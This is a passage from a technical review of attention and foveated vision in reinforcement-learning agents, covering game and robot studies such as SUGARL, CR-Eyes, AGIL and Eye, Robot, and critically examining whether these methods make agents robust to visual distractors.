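Choosing where to look makes gradient training difficult, as ranking patches did for AttentionAgent. A network could output the coordinates of its next glimpse, but there is no formula from the game for how moving the window slightly would change the reward.

In 2014, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind solved this with the recurrent attention model. At each step, a glimpse network receives the location of a small view of the image and the view itself, which is sharp near its centre and coarser further out. It combines them into a list of numbers. A recurrent network uses this list to update its running summary, $h_t$. One part of the agent uses the summary to choose a game action, and another uses it to choose the next location, $\ell_t$.

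The location is partly random. The network calculates the centre of a normal distribution, and the program draws the actual location from around that centre. The reward need not be differentiable in the location, since training only has to change how probable each location is. The policy gradient gives the direction of that change:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\ell_t\mid h_t)\,(R-b)\right].$$

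Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(\ell_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability (strictly, the density) of the chosen location, $R$ is the total reward of the game, and $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. Training makes the locations chosen in a game more likely if the total reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

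For example, suppose the agent looks once per game, to the left or to the right with equal probability. It catches the ball in 90% of games after looking left and in 50% after looking right. A catch earns 1 point and a miss earns 0, so the average score is 0.7. A single weight controls the choice, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight is 0.5 for a look to the left and −0.5 for a look to the right.

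| Look | Result | How often | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Catch | 45% | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Left | Miss | 5% | 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.35 |
| Right | Catch | 25% | −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 |
| Right | Miss | 25% | −0.5 × (−0.7) = 0.35 |

The average contribution is 0.10, which correctly makes looking left more likely. But single games vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.21, and a quarter of all games contribute strongly in the correct direction only because a look to the right happened to end in a miss. Averaging about 425 games reduces the standard error to a tenth of the gradient. Without the baseline, the average would be the same, but the agent would need almost four times as many games for the same precision. The problem is harder with many looks per game, because all of them must be evaluated from one final reward.

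Mnih and colleagues tested the model on a simple catching game as well as on images. A ball falls from the top of a small screen, bouncing off the sides, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. It earns a reward only if the paddle is under the ball when it lands. The agent was not rewarded for looking at the ball, but it learned to follow the ball with its gaze. This shows that an agent can learn where to look from reward alone. Because the game was the same in training and testing, the result doesn't show how the agent would respond to a second ball or a patterned background.

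### SUGARL: rewarding useful looks

*Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (Shang and Ryoo, 2023) extended the idea to 26 Atari games. Its method, SUGARL, can be added to standard training algorithms such as DQN. At each step, the agent chooses both a game action, such as moving left, and one of 16 positions for its window.

A single policy could choose both together, but a game with 18 actions would then have $18\times 16=288$ combinations to learn about. SUGARL gives the network separate outputs for moving and looking, so it needs only 34. In the DQN version, the value of a combination is the sum of the two parts, and the training target is

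$$y=r+\beta r_{\text{look}}+\gamma\left(\max_{a'}Q_{\text{move}}(o',a')+\max_{\ell'}Q_{\text{look}}(o',\ell')\right),$$

where $o'$ is the next observation, $r$ is the game's reward, and $\beta$ sets the weight of an extra reward for looking. There is no need for a gradient through the choice of location, because the network estimates a value for each of the 16 positions and picks the highest. The sum has a cost, however. It cannot express that looking left is valuable only when the agent also moves left.

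The extra reward comes from a second network that receives two successive observations and guesses which game action the agent took between them. If it gives the true action $a$ a probability of $p(a\mid o,o')$, then

$$r_{\text{look}}=-\bigl(1-p(a\mid o,o')\bigr).$$

A view of the player's figure moving left makes the action easy to guess. If the second network gives "left" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.1. From a view of empty background, the network might give "left" only 0.2, for a penalty of 0.8. *TaskSense* used a similar signal to train attention in control tasks. The signal favours views of things the agent controls, which are not always what it most needs to see. In Pong, it would reward watching the agent's own paddle even when the ball is elsewhere. Shang and Ryoo acknowledge that the reward covers only predictions about the agent and suggest adding predictions about other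 objects.

The weight $\beta$ is the average reward per step of a reference player, so the penalties don't overwhelm the game's own reward. The reference scores came from agents trained with full vision or from the highest possible score in the game. SUGARL's training therefore depended partly on what an agent could achieve with the full screen.

Finally, the agent combines its last few views into one image, with each view at its original position. This enlarges the area it can use, although some parts of the image are out of date. Because it keeps older views, a distractor can remain in its input for several steps after the window has moved away.

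### How SUGARL compared with full images

The windows were 20, 30 or 50 pixels square on an 84-by-84 screen, covering 6%, 13% or 35% of it. In half the experiments, the agent saw nothing outside the window. In the others, it also saw the surroundings at a resolution of 20 by 20. Each agent trained for one million steps, with five training runs per game. Shang and Ryoo report the mean of the middle half of the scores, scaled so that a DQN agent trained on full images for the same number of steps scores 1.

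With a 50-pixel window and no surroundings, removing parts of the method had large effects:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete SUGARL | 0.805 |
| No reward for looking | 0.421 |
| Random looks, with pasted views | 0.367 |
| No reward for looking and no pasted views | 0.231 |

Without the extra reward, agents that learned where to look did only slightly better than agents that looked at random. They evidently learned little about where to look from the game's reward alone, at least over a million steps, which is consistent with the noise in the catching example.

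Shang and Ryoo also tested windows that never moved, a control that the AttentionAgent study lacked. SUGARL outperformed windows fixed at the centre, upper left or bottom right at every window size. But at 50 pixels its lead over the centre and bottom-right windows was fairly small, because those areas usually contain most of what matters in Atari games. Choosing where to look became important when the window was smaller.

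With the blurred surroundings, SUGARL scored between 0.01 and 0.2 above the agent with full images. Shang and Ryoo suggest that choosing views lets the agent filter out irrelevant information. The evidence for this is limited. With the 50-pixel window, SUGARL was ahead in 13 of the 26 games, as one would expect of two equally good agents. Only SUGARL received the extra reward, which trained its moves as well as its choice of where to look. These scores were also taken after a million steps, which is early in training. After five million, the full-image agent scored 4.1 on the same scale, and SUGARL with a limited view was still improving but more slowly.

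All of these tests used the unmodified games, so they measure how well an agent plays under a limited view but do not show what happens when the game changes. Agents in the two settings would probably respond differently to a new decoration. An agent that sees only its window has the guarantee described above as long as the window never lands on the decoration. The agent that also sees the surroundings outscored the full-image agent, but it lacks this guarantee because some trace of the decoration can reach the network at every step.

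A simple next step would be to run the trained agents with the side bars or coloured blobs from the AttentionAgent tests. The fixed and random windows could serve as controls.

Outside games, Shang and Ryoo compared a movable view with AttentionAgent's kind of selection in five simulated robot-arm tasks. They gave SUGARL a camera it could move and tested it against an agent with learned attention based on the work of Tang and colleagues. A version of SUGARL with a recurrent memory scored about two to four times as high as that agent in every task. A moving camera can look behind an obstacle, which selecting patches from an existing image cannot do, so SUGARL may have scored higher because it had better information, not because it was better at selecting. These tests did not alter the scenes after training either.

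### CR-Eyes and human gaze

People playing Atari games also look at one part of the screen at a time. *CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) adapts SUGARL to study whether trained agents look in the same places as people. Its agent can move its view among 25 positions and receives its last four views as a form of working memory. Larger eye movements take more time, according to an established model of human vision, and also lose the agent points. The agent can pause the game to look around, again with a penalty.

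The agent learned how to play and where to look from the game's score and these penalties, without imitating recorded gazes. Lorenz and colleagues used human data only to set the size of the penalties, then compared the results with Atari-HEAD, a collection of eye-tracking recordings from people who could also pause their games.

| Game | Non-expert people | CR-Eyes without pausing | CR-Eyes with pausing | DQN with full images |
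|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 620 | 495 | 619 | 6,012 |
| Seaquest | 156 | 20 | 68 | 5,286 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,087 | 5,112 | 8,649 | 19,950 |

CR-Eyes scored close to the non-experts in Asterix and H.E.R.O. but not in Seaquest. Pausing raised its scores far less than it raised people's. With pausing, people scored 135,000 in Asterix and 64,710 in Seaquest. People paused mainly in complicated situations, while the agent tended to pause shortly before it lost. The DQN agent scored much higher than CR-Eyes, but the two differed in training as well as in vision, so the gap does not show how much the limited view lowered CR-Eyes' scores.

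Maps of where the agent looked most often were similar to human ones early in the game, but the order in which it looked at things was different. In one Asterix sequence, the agent kept looking at an empty area on the middle right while the player's figure was at the top left. More generally, it often missed approaching enemies. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that very different ways of looking can produce similar maps.

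This also affects how much the maps can reveal about robustness. An agent may look at the right things for most of an episode but be looking elsewhere when an enemy arrives. Lorenz and colleagues tested CR-Eyes only in games with their normal appearance. A useful test with altered games would record where the agent looked at each moment as well as its score. The recording could distinguish an agent that looked at a new distractor and lost track of the enemy from one that kept the enemy in view but chose the wrong move.

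## Foveated vision: a sharp centre and a coarse surround

An agent with a small window can miss an enemy that approaches from outside it. A foveated input reduces this risk by showing the whole scene, sharp near one point (the gaze point) and coarser farther away. The name comes from the fovea, the small part of the retina where human vision is sharpest. The gaze point may stay at the centre of the screen or move from step to step.

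Game studies have found that foveation can raise scores or save computation. They have not shown that it helps an agent cope with a changed game, and it may not always help, because the agent can still see distractors in the coarse surround.

### How to make a foveated image

The simplest method uses nested crops. Suppose a game screen is 336 by 336 pixels and the gaze point is at its centre. The designer cuts out four squares of different sizes around that point and shrinks each one to 42 by 42 pixels.

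| Width of the crop on the screen | Share of the screen covered | Screen pixels averaged into each input pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | 100% | 64 |
| 168 | 25% | 16 |
| 84 | 6.25% | 4 |
| 42 | 1.6% | 1 |

The four crops contain $4\times 42^2=7{,}056$ pixels in all. That is a sixteenth of the 112,896 pixels on the screen, and exactly as many as in the 84-by-84 frame that Atari agents usually receive. In general, if there are $n$ crops of $k$ by $k$ pixels and each covers half the width of the next larger one, the input contains this share of the full image:

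$$\frac{nk^2}{(2^{n-1}k)^2}=\frac{n}{4^{\,n-1}} .$$

With five crops, the share falls to about 2%.

Each pixel in a uniform 84-by-84 version of the same screen averages 16 screen pixels. The foveated input is therefore sharper than the uniform one in the central 6% of the screen, equally sharp in the next 19%, and coarser in the remaining 75%. A ball four pixels wide on the screen is one pixel wide in the uniform image. In the foveated input, it is four pixels wide at the gaze point but half a pixel wide near the edge, where it may be too faint to notice.

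A designer can get a similar effect by keeping most rows and columns of pixels near the centre and dropping more and more of them farther out. Unlike averaging, this can make a small object in the surround vanish if it falls between the remaining rows. In *Biologically Inspired Deep Learning Model for Efficient Foveal-Peripheral Vision*, Lukanov, König and Pipa (2021) sample pixels from concentric squares around the gaze point. A designer can also blur the image more heavily with distance from the gaze point. A blurred image can have as many pixels as the original, so blur removes detail without necessarily making the network smaller.

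### What foveation does to a distractor

A foveated input does not meet the conditions of the invariance argument, since a change anywhere on the screen can alter some of the pixels that the controller receives. It can still change how much of the input a distractor takes up. Suppose a square of 16 by 16 pixels appears on the 336-by-336 screen:

| Input | Pixels that the square takes up | Share of the input |
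|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 84 by 84 | 16 | 0.23% |
| Foveated, square far from the gaze point | 4 | 0.06% |
| Foveated, square at the gaze point | 340 | 4.8% |

Far from the gaze point, the square takes up a quarter of the space it would in the uniform image. At the gaze point, it appears in all four crops and takes up about 21 times as much space as in the uniform image. Foveation therefore makes a distractor less prominent only if the agent looks elsewhere, and much more prominent if the agent looks at it.

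Coarse vision also filters out some distractors better than others. Averaging 64 pixels of independent random noise reduces its standard deviation to an eighth, so fine noise largely disappears from the widest crop. A new background colour remains, because averaging pixels of the same colour leaves that colour unchanged. An image that is coarse everywhere would suppress fine noise just as well, so a test of foveation needs a uniformly coarse agent for comparison.

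### Psychlab: a fixed fovea in laser tag

Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built *Psychlab*, a simulated psychology laboratory inside DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game world. They used it to test the eyesight of UNREAL, a reinforcement-learning agent with a convolutional network. In one test, the agent had to identify the orientation of a C-shaped ring shown at different sizes. When both viewed the rings at 84 by 84 pixels, the agent needed larger rings than a person did.

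The agent also learned faster about large objects. It needed less practice to learn to point at the letter E when the letter was large. In another version, it earned 2 points for pointing at one object and 1 point for the other. It tended to learn to choose the 2-point object when both were the same size, but the 1-point object when that one was larger. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this happens because a convolutional network uses the same weights everywhere and adds up the corrections from all parts of the image, so a large object contributes to more of them.

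For this reason they added a fovea, which enlarges whatever is in the centre of the image. They chose laser tag because the agent usually turns to bring the most valuable objects into the middle of its view. The game produced images of 168 by 168 pixels, and the program dropped rows and columns, mostly towards the edges, until 84 by 84 remained. The network did not change. The foveated agent scored higher on all eight laser-tag tasks than the same agent given ordinary 84-by-84 images.

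Improvement in all eight cases would be unlikely if the fovea made no difference. But the foveated agent's images started with four times as many pixels, so it saw detail at the centre that the ordinary agent did not, and it also saw central objects at a larger size. Stretching the middle of an ordinary 84-by-84 image would enlarge the objects without adding detail, and would show whether the detail or the size mattered.

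The comparison does not include levels whose appearance changed after training. The pointing experiment suggests one risk in such levels. If a large new object drifted into the middle of the view, the fovea would enlarge it further.

### AGIL: foveated frames from human gaze

In *AGIL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) placed the sharp spot where people had looked. They recorded the eye movements and key presses of three amateur players in eight Atari games, about 22 hours of play in all. The games advanced only while the player pressed a key, which gave players time to think. A program then kept each frame sharp at the player's recorded gaze point and blurred the rest according to how densely nerve cells cover the human retina.

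One network learned to predict the players' actions from the original frame alone, and another learned to predict them from both the original and the foveated frame. Adding the foveated frame raised accuracy from 54.6% to 65.1% in Ms. Pac-Man and from 46.0% to 51.4% in Seaquest, a submarine game. It made no appreciable difference in Freeway, Enduro or Riverraid.

The second network still received the original frame, so foveation only added information about where the player was looking. Zhang and colleagues describe Seaquest scenes with two identical enemies, one to the left of the submarine and one above it. The player's gaze shows which enemy is the target, and so whether the player will move left or up. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to know a person's gaze, and doesn't test whether seeing less helps.

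No recorded gaze point is available when an agent plays by itself, so the researchers trained a separate network to predict gaze and used its prediction as a soft mask over the frame. The agent again received the masked frame alongside the original. This raised the average score in Ms. Pac-Man from 1,070 to 1,755 and in Breakout from 1.6 to 19.9. These agents did not receive the blurred frames, so their scores don't show how well a foveated agent plays. Each game also looked the same in training and testing.

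The gaze recordings suggest that people who are playing do not look mainly at what stands out. A standard model that picks out regions by colour, brightness and edge direction predicted the players' gaze poorly, and in five of the eight games it did worse than chance on a common accuracy measure. The recordings do not show whether a network trained to predict the players' gaze would also ignore a new, conspicuous distractor, but the robot experiments below give a partial answer.

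### Pong with fewer neurons and connections

*Foveal vision reduces neural resources in agent-based game learning* (2025) provides the clearest measurements of efficiency. It compares Pong agents that receive an image of uniform resolution with agents that receive a very coarse image of the whole screen plus a small, sharp crop that can move. The crop comes from a frame of 40 by 40 grey pixels.

Both kinds of agent were deep Q-networks. The foveated ones also had a controller that moved the crop, which the researchers trained first and then froze. They rewarded it for keeping the ball in the middle of the crop and penalized it for losing the ball. The win score is the agent's share of all points in the game, so 50% means an even match.

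| Agent's input | Neurons | Connections | Computing operations | Win score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40, one frame | 9,510 | 2.10 million | 6.21 million | 24.0% |
| 16 × 16, four frames | 4,900 | 0.71 million | 6.34 million | 43.2% |
| 40 × 40, four frames | 28,700 | 5.62 million | 42.0 million | 80.7% |
| 16 × 16 plus 12 × 12 fovea, one frame | 3,440 | 0.79 million | 2.08 million | 61.4% |
| 8 × 8 plus 12 × 12 fovea, two frames | 2,860 | 0.47 million | 1.97 million | 80.2% |
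| 16 × 16 plus 12 × 12 fovea, two frames | 6,320 | 0.94 million | 3.84 million | 82.4% |

The best foveated agent in the table matched the best uniform agent while using less than a quarter of the neurons, a sixth of the connections and about an eleventh of the computation. The version with the coarser 8-by-8 surround scored almost as well and needed about a twentieth of the computation.

But part of this saving comes from help that only the foveated agents received, rather than from the shape of the input. The designers decided that the fovea should follow the ball and rewarded it for doing so. The foveated agents also received the fovea's position and velocity as numbers. If the fovea follows the ball well, those numbers indicate where the ball is and how it is moving. This probably explains how a foveated agent could win with a single frame, which does not show motion. A fairer comparison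 would give the uniform agent the same numbers.

*Foveal vision reduces neural resources in agent-based game learning* does not test an altered version of Pong. An agent whose fovea follows the ball should be fairly safe from a small decoration in a corner. Recolouring the ball, however, might cause the fovea to lose its target, and the position and velocity values would then also mislead the agent. Adding a second, harmless ball would be a good test, since the fovea could follow the wrong one.

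### Retina-like layers without a fovea

A network can imitate the retina without having a fovea. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to find food and avoid poison in a simulation based on Doom. They named the successive layers of the agents' network after stages of animal vision, such as photoreceptors and retinal ganglion cells, but these are ordinary convolutional layers with the same resolution across the whole view.

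A larger vision network helped agents with memory survive longer when photographs represented the food, but helped less when simpler pictures represented it. The survival times come from the last part of training, on the same task, so they do not measure transfer.

### Foveation and adversarial images

Adversarial images provide an indirect argument that foveation might make vision more robust. These images contain small, deliberate changes, often too faint for people to notice, that cause an image classifier to give the wrong answer. An attacker usually calculates the changes for the exact pixels the classifier receives, so blurring or resampling the image around a gaze point may disrupt them. However, an attacker who knows about the foveation can account for it, and changes near the gaze point remain sharp. Even a successful defence would not show that foveation makes game agents robust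 to changed environments, because a change such as a new floor texture is large, easy to see and not designed to fool a particular network. A game agent that looks at the wrong place may also act badly and then face a situation it has never encountered, whereas a classifier gives only one answer about a fixed image.

### EyeRobot: equal numbers of pixels

The closest study to a matched comparison is *Eye, Robot* (Kerr, Hari and colleagues, 2025), which used a robot arm with a camera at its base that could turn and tilt. The arm learned to copy recorded demonstrations, while the camera learned where to point through reinforcement learning, with higher rewards when its view allowed the arm's network to predict the demonstrated movement accurately.

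The foveated version received four nested crops, each shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The uniform version received one image of 448 by 448 pixels. Both inputs contain 200,704 pixels and produce the same number of tokens, the pieces into which a transformer divides its input. The foveated robot saw the centre in more detail, but its input was no larger.

In the test, the gripper had to hover above an emergency-stop button while a person moved the button to ten places, first in small steps and then in large jumps. The researchers measured how far the gripper ended up from the button and how long it took to settle.

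| Button moved | Foveated error | Uniform error | Foveated settling time | Uniform settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In small steps | 4.0 cm | 5.9 cm | 4.2 s | 5.3 s |
| In large jumps | 4.7 cm | 6.9 cm | 5.8 s | 7.1 s |

The foveated robot was about a third more accurate and settled about a fifth faster. These are the comparison's only measured results, and they come from one trial of each kind, with no measure of variation between training runs. They also concern precision, which a sharper view of the button would improve even if nothing else in the room changed.

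The evidence on distractors comes from videos. When a person put a yellow cup on the table, the uniform robot divided its attention between the cup and the button, and slowly moving the cup could make the robot lose the button completely. The foveated robot kept looking at the button. Kerr and colleagues do not report how many times they tried this or how often each robot failed.

The result is consistent with the arithmetic above. While the camera points at the button, the button fills much of the foveated input and a cup off to the side fills little of it, so the robot can more easily keep looking at the button. If the robot looked at the cup first, the same process could keep its gaze on the cup instead of the button.

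The claim about distance also comes from videos. As a person carried a stuffed bear away from the camera, the robot with uniform vision lost it after about 2 metres, while the foveated one followed it about five times as far. Resolution is enough to explain the difference, since the bear shrinks to almost nothing in the uniform image but stays recognisable in the sharpest crop.

### Look, Focus, Act: counting successes among distractors

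In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded where a person looked while operating a two-armed robot through a headset, then trained networks to copy the movements. They used six simulated tasks, such as threading a needle, and two on a real robot. They counted successes with and without distractors, which were small objects of various colours and shapes placed near the objects the robot had to handle.

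They compared three ways of dividing the camera image:

- The fine version has 324 small patches of equal size.
- The coarse version has 20 large patches of equal size.
- The foveated version has 20 patches, small at the gaze point and larger farther out. The program shrinks the large ones to the size of the small ones.

They built two foveated robots. In one, a separate network reads a reduced copy of the whole image and predicts where a person would look. In the other, the network that moves the arms also predicts the next gaze point from its current foveated view. Averaging the published success rates over the six simulated tasks gives these percentages:

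| Version | Trained from scratch | With distractors | Pretrained on images | With distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 45.5 | 30.0 | 69.5 | 45.3 |
| Coarse | 52.2 | 37.3 | 66.3 | 36.0 |
| Foveated, gaze from the whole image | 67.7 | 49.0 | 73.8 | 50.5 |
| Foveated, gaze from the foveated view | 51.0 | 48.0 | 62.7 | 50.2 |

The two foveated robots had the highest averages when distractors were present, but the one that predicted gaze from the whole image was also the best without them. Distractors lowered its score about as much as they lowered the fine version's (23 points against 24 with pretraining). Its higher score with distractors therefore mostly reflects better general performance.

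The robot that predicted gaze from its foveated view lost less, 3 points without pretraining and 12.5 with it, probably because distractors in the coarse surround had little influence on where it looked next. The separate gaze network processed the whole image, and Chuang and colleagues report that distractors could pull its predictions off target. In the test-tube pouring task, without pretraining, distractors reduced the success rate from 84% to 38% for the robot with the separate gaze network, but only from 78% to 68% for the other foveated robot.

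The same coarse surround hurt performance when the next target was small and far from the gaze point. One task required shifting gaze from a package to a small hook. Without pretraining or distractors, the robot that relied on its foveated view succeeded in 12% of trials, compared with 56% for the robot whose gaze network read the whole image.

The comparison was not fully matched. The foveated robots learned from human gaze and received the predicted gaze point as an extra input, while the uniform ones did neither. The coarse and foveated versions had the same number of patches but different numbers of pixels. The researchers reported the best of ten evaluations during training, with 50 attempts each, which tends to overstate success. Giving the fine version the predicted gaze point, or fixing the sharp spot at the centre of the image, would help isolate the effect of foveation.

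On the real robot, the differences in success rate were small. With distractors, the foveated version dropped a ball into a hoop in 56% of attempts, compared with 48% for the fine version. The fine version did better at inserting a toothbrush into a hole, succeeding in 18% of attempts compared with 14%. With 50 attempts each, chance could explain both differences. The saving in computation was much clearer, as the foveated version with the separate gaze network trained almost seven times as fast as the fine version.

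## Attention weights and information penalties

Designers can let an agent see the whole screen sharply but limit how much each part affects its decisions, whereas a foveated input shows most of the screen coarsely. With soft attention, the agent gives every region a weight and passes the weighted sum to its controller. With an information penalty, training penalizes the agent for how much information about the image its internal representation contains. Neither method hides any region completely, so a change anywhere on the screen can still affect the agent's decisions. How well it copes with a changed game depends on what information it has learned to discount.

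### How a small weight can change an action

In soft attention, each region $i$ has a score $s_i$ and a list of numbers $v_i$, called its value, that describes its content. The agent computes

$$y=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

The weights $a_i$ add up to 1, and none is exactly zero. A region contributes its weight times its value, so a small weight does not guarantee a small effect.

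Suppose one number in $y$ gives the ball's position in Breakout. The paddle moves left if the number is negative and right if it is positive. The ball is on the left, with a weight of 0.90 and a value of −1. The background has a weight of 0.10 and a value of 0, so the output is −0.90. Then a decoration appears and gets a weight of 0.05, and the other weights shrink in proportion.

| Value of the decoration | Output | Paddle moves |
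|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.855 | Left |
| 4 | −0.655 | Left |
| 20 | 0.145 | Right |

If a distractor takes weight $w$ and has value $v_d$, the output changes from $y$ to $(1-w)y+wv_d$. A decoration with a weight of 5% reverses the paddle's direction if its value exceeds 17.1. Training does not limit the values of unfamiliar content. If a designer capped all values between −1 and 1, the same decoration could shift the output by at most 0.095.

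Many small weights can also add up. In a grid of 540 positions where the ball scores 6 and every other position scores 0, the ball's weight is $e^6/(e^6+539)$, or about 43%. If a new background raises every other score to 1, the ball's weight falls to 22%, even though the ball looks the same. An agent that kept only the highest-scoring position would still choose the ball.

### An agent that sends out queries

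*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an Atari agent whose controller directs its own attention. A convolutional network with memory turns each colour frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. Each position has a key, which determines its score, and a value. Both the key and the value include 64 fixed numbers that encode the position's location.

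The controller, an LSTM, produces four queries from its memory of the previous steps. The agent compares each query with all 540 keys, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values, so the controller receives four lists of 184 numbers, 736 in all, instead of the 100,800 numbers in the frame. A query can match a kind of content, such as an enemy, or a particular place on the screen.

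AttentionAgent's selector has no such feedback from its controller. To measure the value of feedback, Mott and colleagues trained two versions of their own agent without it on seven games. One used the same four queries at every step, and the other weighted each position by the size of its key. The agent with feedback had a median score of 541% of human level, compared with about 275% for each of the others. The paper reports significant drops without feedback in six games, but in its table all three versions scored about the same in Enduro, so only five games had clear drops. In Seaquest, the version with fixed queries scored 1,436%, compared with 28% for the agent with feedback. That agent reached 547% in Seaquest elsewhere in the paper, so chance or the length of training may matter a lot in that game.

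Across 57 games, the agent's median score was 407%, compared with 285% for an agent without the attention bottleneck. The agent without the bottleneck also had a different network and no memory, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to attention alone.

### The pasted fish

Mott and colleagues also checked whether the agent had memorised when enemies appear. At the start of a Seaquest episode, they pasted an extra fish into the frames. It came from the left, where no fish appeared at that point in training episodes. The agent attended to it, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the image, so the agent turned back and fired again.

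The agent had evidently learned to respond to fish wherever they appear. This helps when a game rearranges familiar objects, but it does not make the agent resistant to distraction. The pasted fish could neither harm the player nor earn points, so it was a distractor, and the agent fired two shots at it. No agent could have known from the first frame that this fish was a distractor. Mott and colleagues show only one sequence and do not show how an agent without attention would have reacted.

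The queries could create another weakness. In Space Invaders, the agent kept its attention on places beside its ship, which Mott and colleagues call tripwires, and moved away when a bullet crossed one. A harmless new object might also make the agent move away, since a query that depends only on location returns whatever is there. The agent also often attended to the score display, the same kind of feature that misled the Sonic agents.

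In a further test, the researchers removed weak influences from the trained agent by setting every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero and rescaling the rest. They ran the agent 15 times with and without this cut-off.

| Game | Score with the cut-off, as a share of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

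None of these differs clearly from 100%, though the margins of error are wide enough to include a loss of a tenth or more. The agent apparently relied mostly on the regions with large weights. A designer could therefore add a cut-off after training to keep distractors with small weights out of the sum. The cut-off would not exclude distractors with large weights, and the researchers tested it only in the normal games.

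### Self-attention added to PPO

Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, added self-attention to the image network of a PPO agent. They trained six variants and an ordinary PPO agent on ten Atari games, three times each, for 40 million steps. They recorded the highest average score each reached during training.

At least one variant beat ordinary PPO in six of the ten games. This comparison favors the variants, because there were six of them and only one baseline. If all seven designs were equally good, PPO would come first in about one game in seven, but it came first in four of the ten. The simplest variant beat PPO in five games. In Demon Attack it scored 315,727 against 222,650, while in Freeway and Krull it led by about 1% or less.

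Four of the six variants add the attention output to the layer's normal output, so the controller still receives all the information. The other two pass on only the attention output, which makes them closer to a visual bottleneck, and they did worse. The version with one attention layer beat PPO in two games, and the two-layer version did so in one. In Demon Attack, the two-layer version scored only 5,510.

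Manchin and colleagues measured scores in the normal games and did not measure transfer. Their results suggest that adding attention can help an agent learn some games, but forcing all visual information through it often lowers the agent's score.

### Recoloured bricks in Breakout

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses "attention" in a different sense. Its agents have ordinary convolutional networks with no built-in attention. The researchers afterwards calculate a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the network's output.

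Their main method starts from the output and divides its value among the units that produced it, then repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. They add up the shares of the pixels in each object and average the totals over 50 fixed images. In Breakout, the objects are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score.

The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, using the same network. A2C, like PPO, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. QR-DQN extends DQN by estimating a range of possible future rewards. During training, they recoloured the bricks at regular intervals and measured the change in score over ten episodes, as a fraction of the original score.

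| Algorithm | Typical final score | Share of attention on the bricks | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | About 400 | About 20% | Almost none |
| PPO | About 400 | About 20% | Almost none |
| DQN | About 200 | About 60% | Loss of nearly the whole score |
| QR-DQN | About 400 | About 60% | Loss of nearly the whole score |

Changes to the score display and the wall above the bricks altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Weak play cannot explain the fragility either, because QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game. All four agents received the whole screen, so agents with full vision can differ greatly in robustness because of how they learned.

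### Does attention to the bricks cause the loss?

Recolouring the bricks caused the drop in score, since nothing else changed. But this doesn't show that high attention to the bricks made the agents fragile, because the algorithms differ in many ways, any of which could affect both the saliency map and the ability to cope with new colours.

One such difference is that DQN and QR-DQN store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. The researchers trained three agents for each of several buffer sizes, from 100 to a million steps. Larger buffers raised the share of attention on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the researchers suspect that something else contributes to its sensitivity.

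This experiment shows that buffer size affects both attention and, at least in DQN, robustness. The change in attention may cause the change in robustness, or both may be separate effects of learning from old experience. A stronger test would keep the algorithm and buffer fixed and change only the agent's reliance on the bricks, for example by penalizing their share of the saliency map.

A saliency map estimates how much the output depends on certain pixels, so an accurate map should predict which changes will hurt performance. The match between attention and fragility in Breakout is therefore not very surprising, and is best read as evidence that the map was accurate in this case.

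### Attention maps as evidence

Researchers often do not test saliency maps in this way. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2020 paper by Atrey, Clary and Jensen, which found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of the claims they based on such maps. A person who sees a bright spot on an enemy can easily invent a strategy to explain it. The maps can also highlight an object because of its size, colour or edges, regardless of what the network has learned.

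In a custom version of Pong, three alternative methods each assigned more than 60% of the relevance to the background, while the main method assigned most of it to the objects. A designer deciding whether to blank out the background would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the method. However, all four methods showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks in Breakout, so comparisons between agents may be more reliable than the share of relevance in any one map.

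The weights in Mott and colleagues' agent are better evidence in one respect, because the agent uses them to compute its output. But a region with a small weight can have a large value, as in the decoration example. The network also mixes neighbouring positions before it applies the weights, and its memory lets information spread further across the grid at each step, so a distractor may influence the controller through a position some distance away. And the map does not show how the controller uses what it receives.

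In the custom Pong game, the researchers linked attention to behaviour more directly. They added a second ball that earned no reward and trained 50 agents with it on screen throughout. The agents paid most attention to the rewarded ball but still attended to the other one. When an agent could reach only one ball, it usually chose the rewarded one but sometimes went for the other, even after training with this distractor.

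### Charging the agent for information

Reward alone gives an agent little reason to ignore something harmless. An information penalty supplies one. Let $O$ be the observation and $Z$ the code that the agent's image network, or encoder, passes to the controller. The agent maximises

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]-\beta\,I(O;Z),$$

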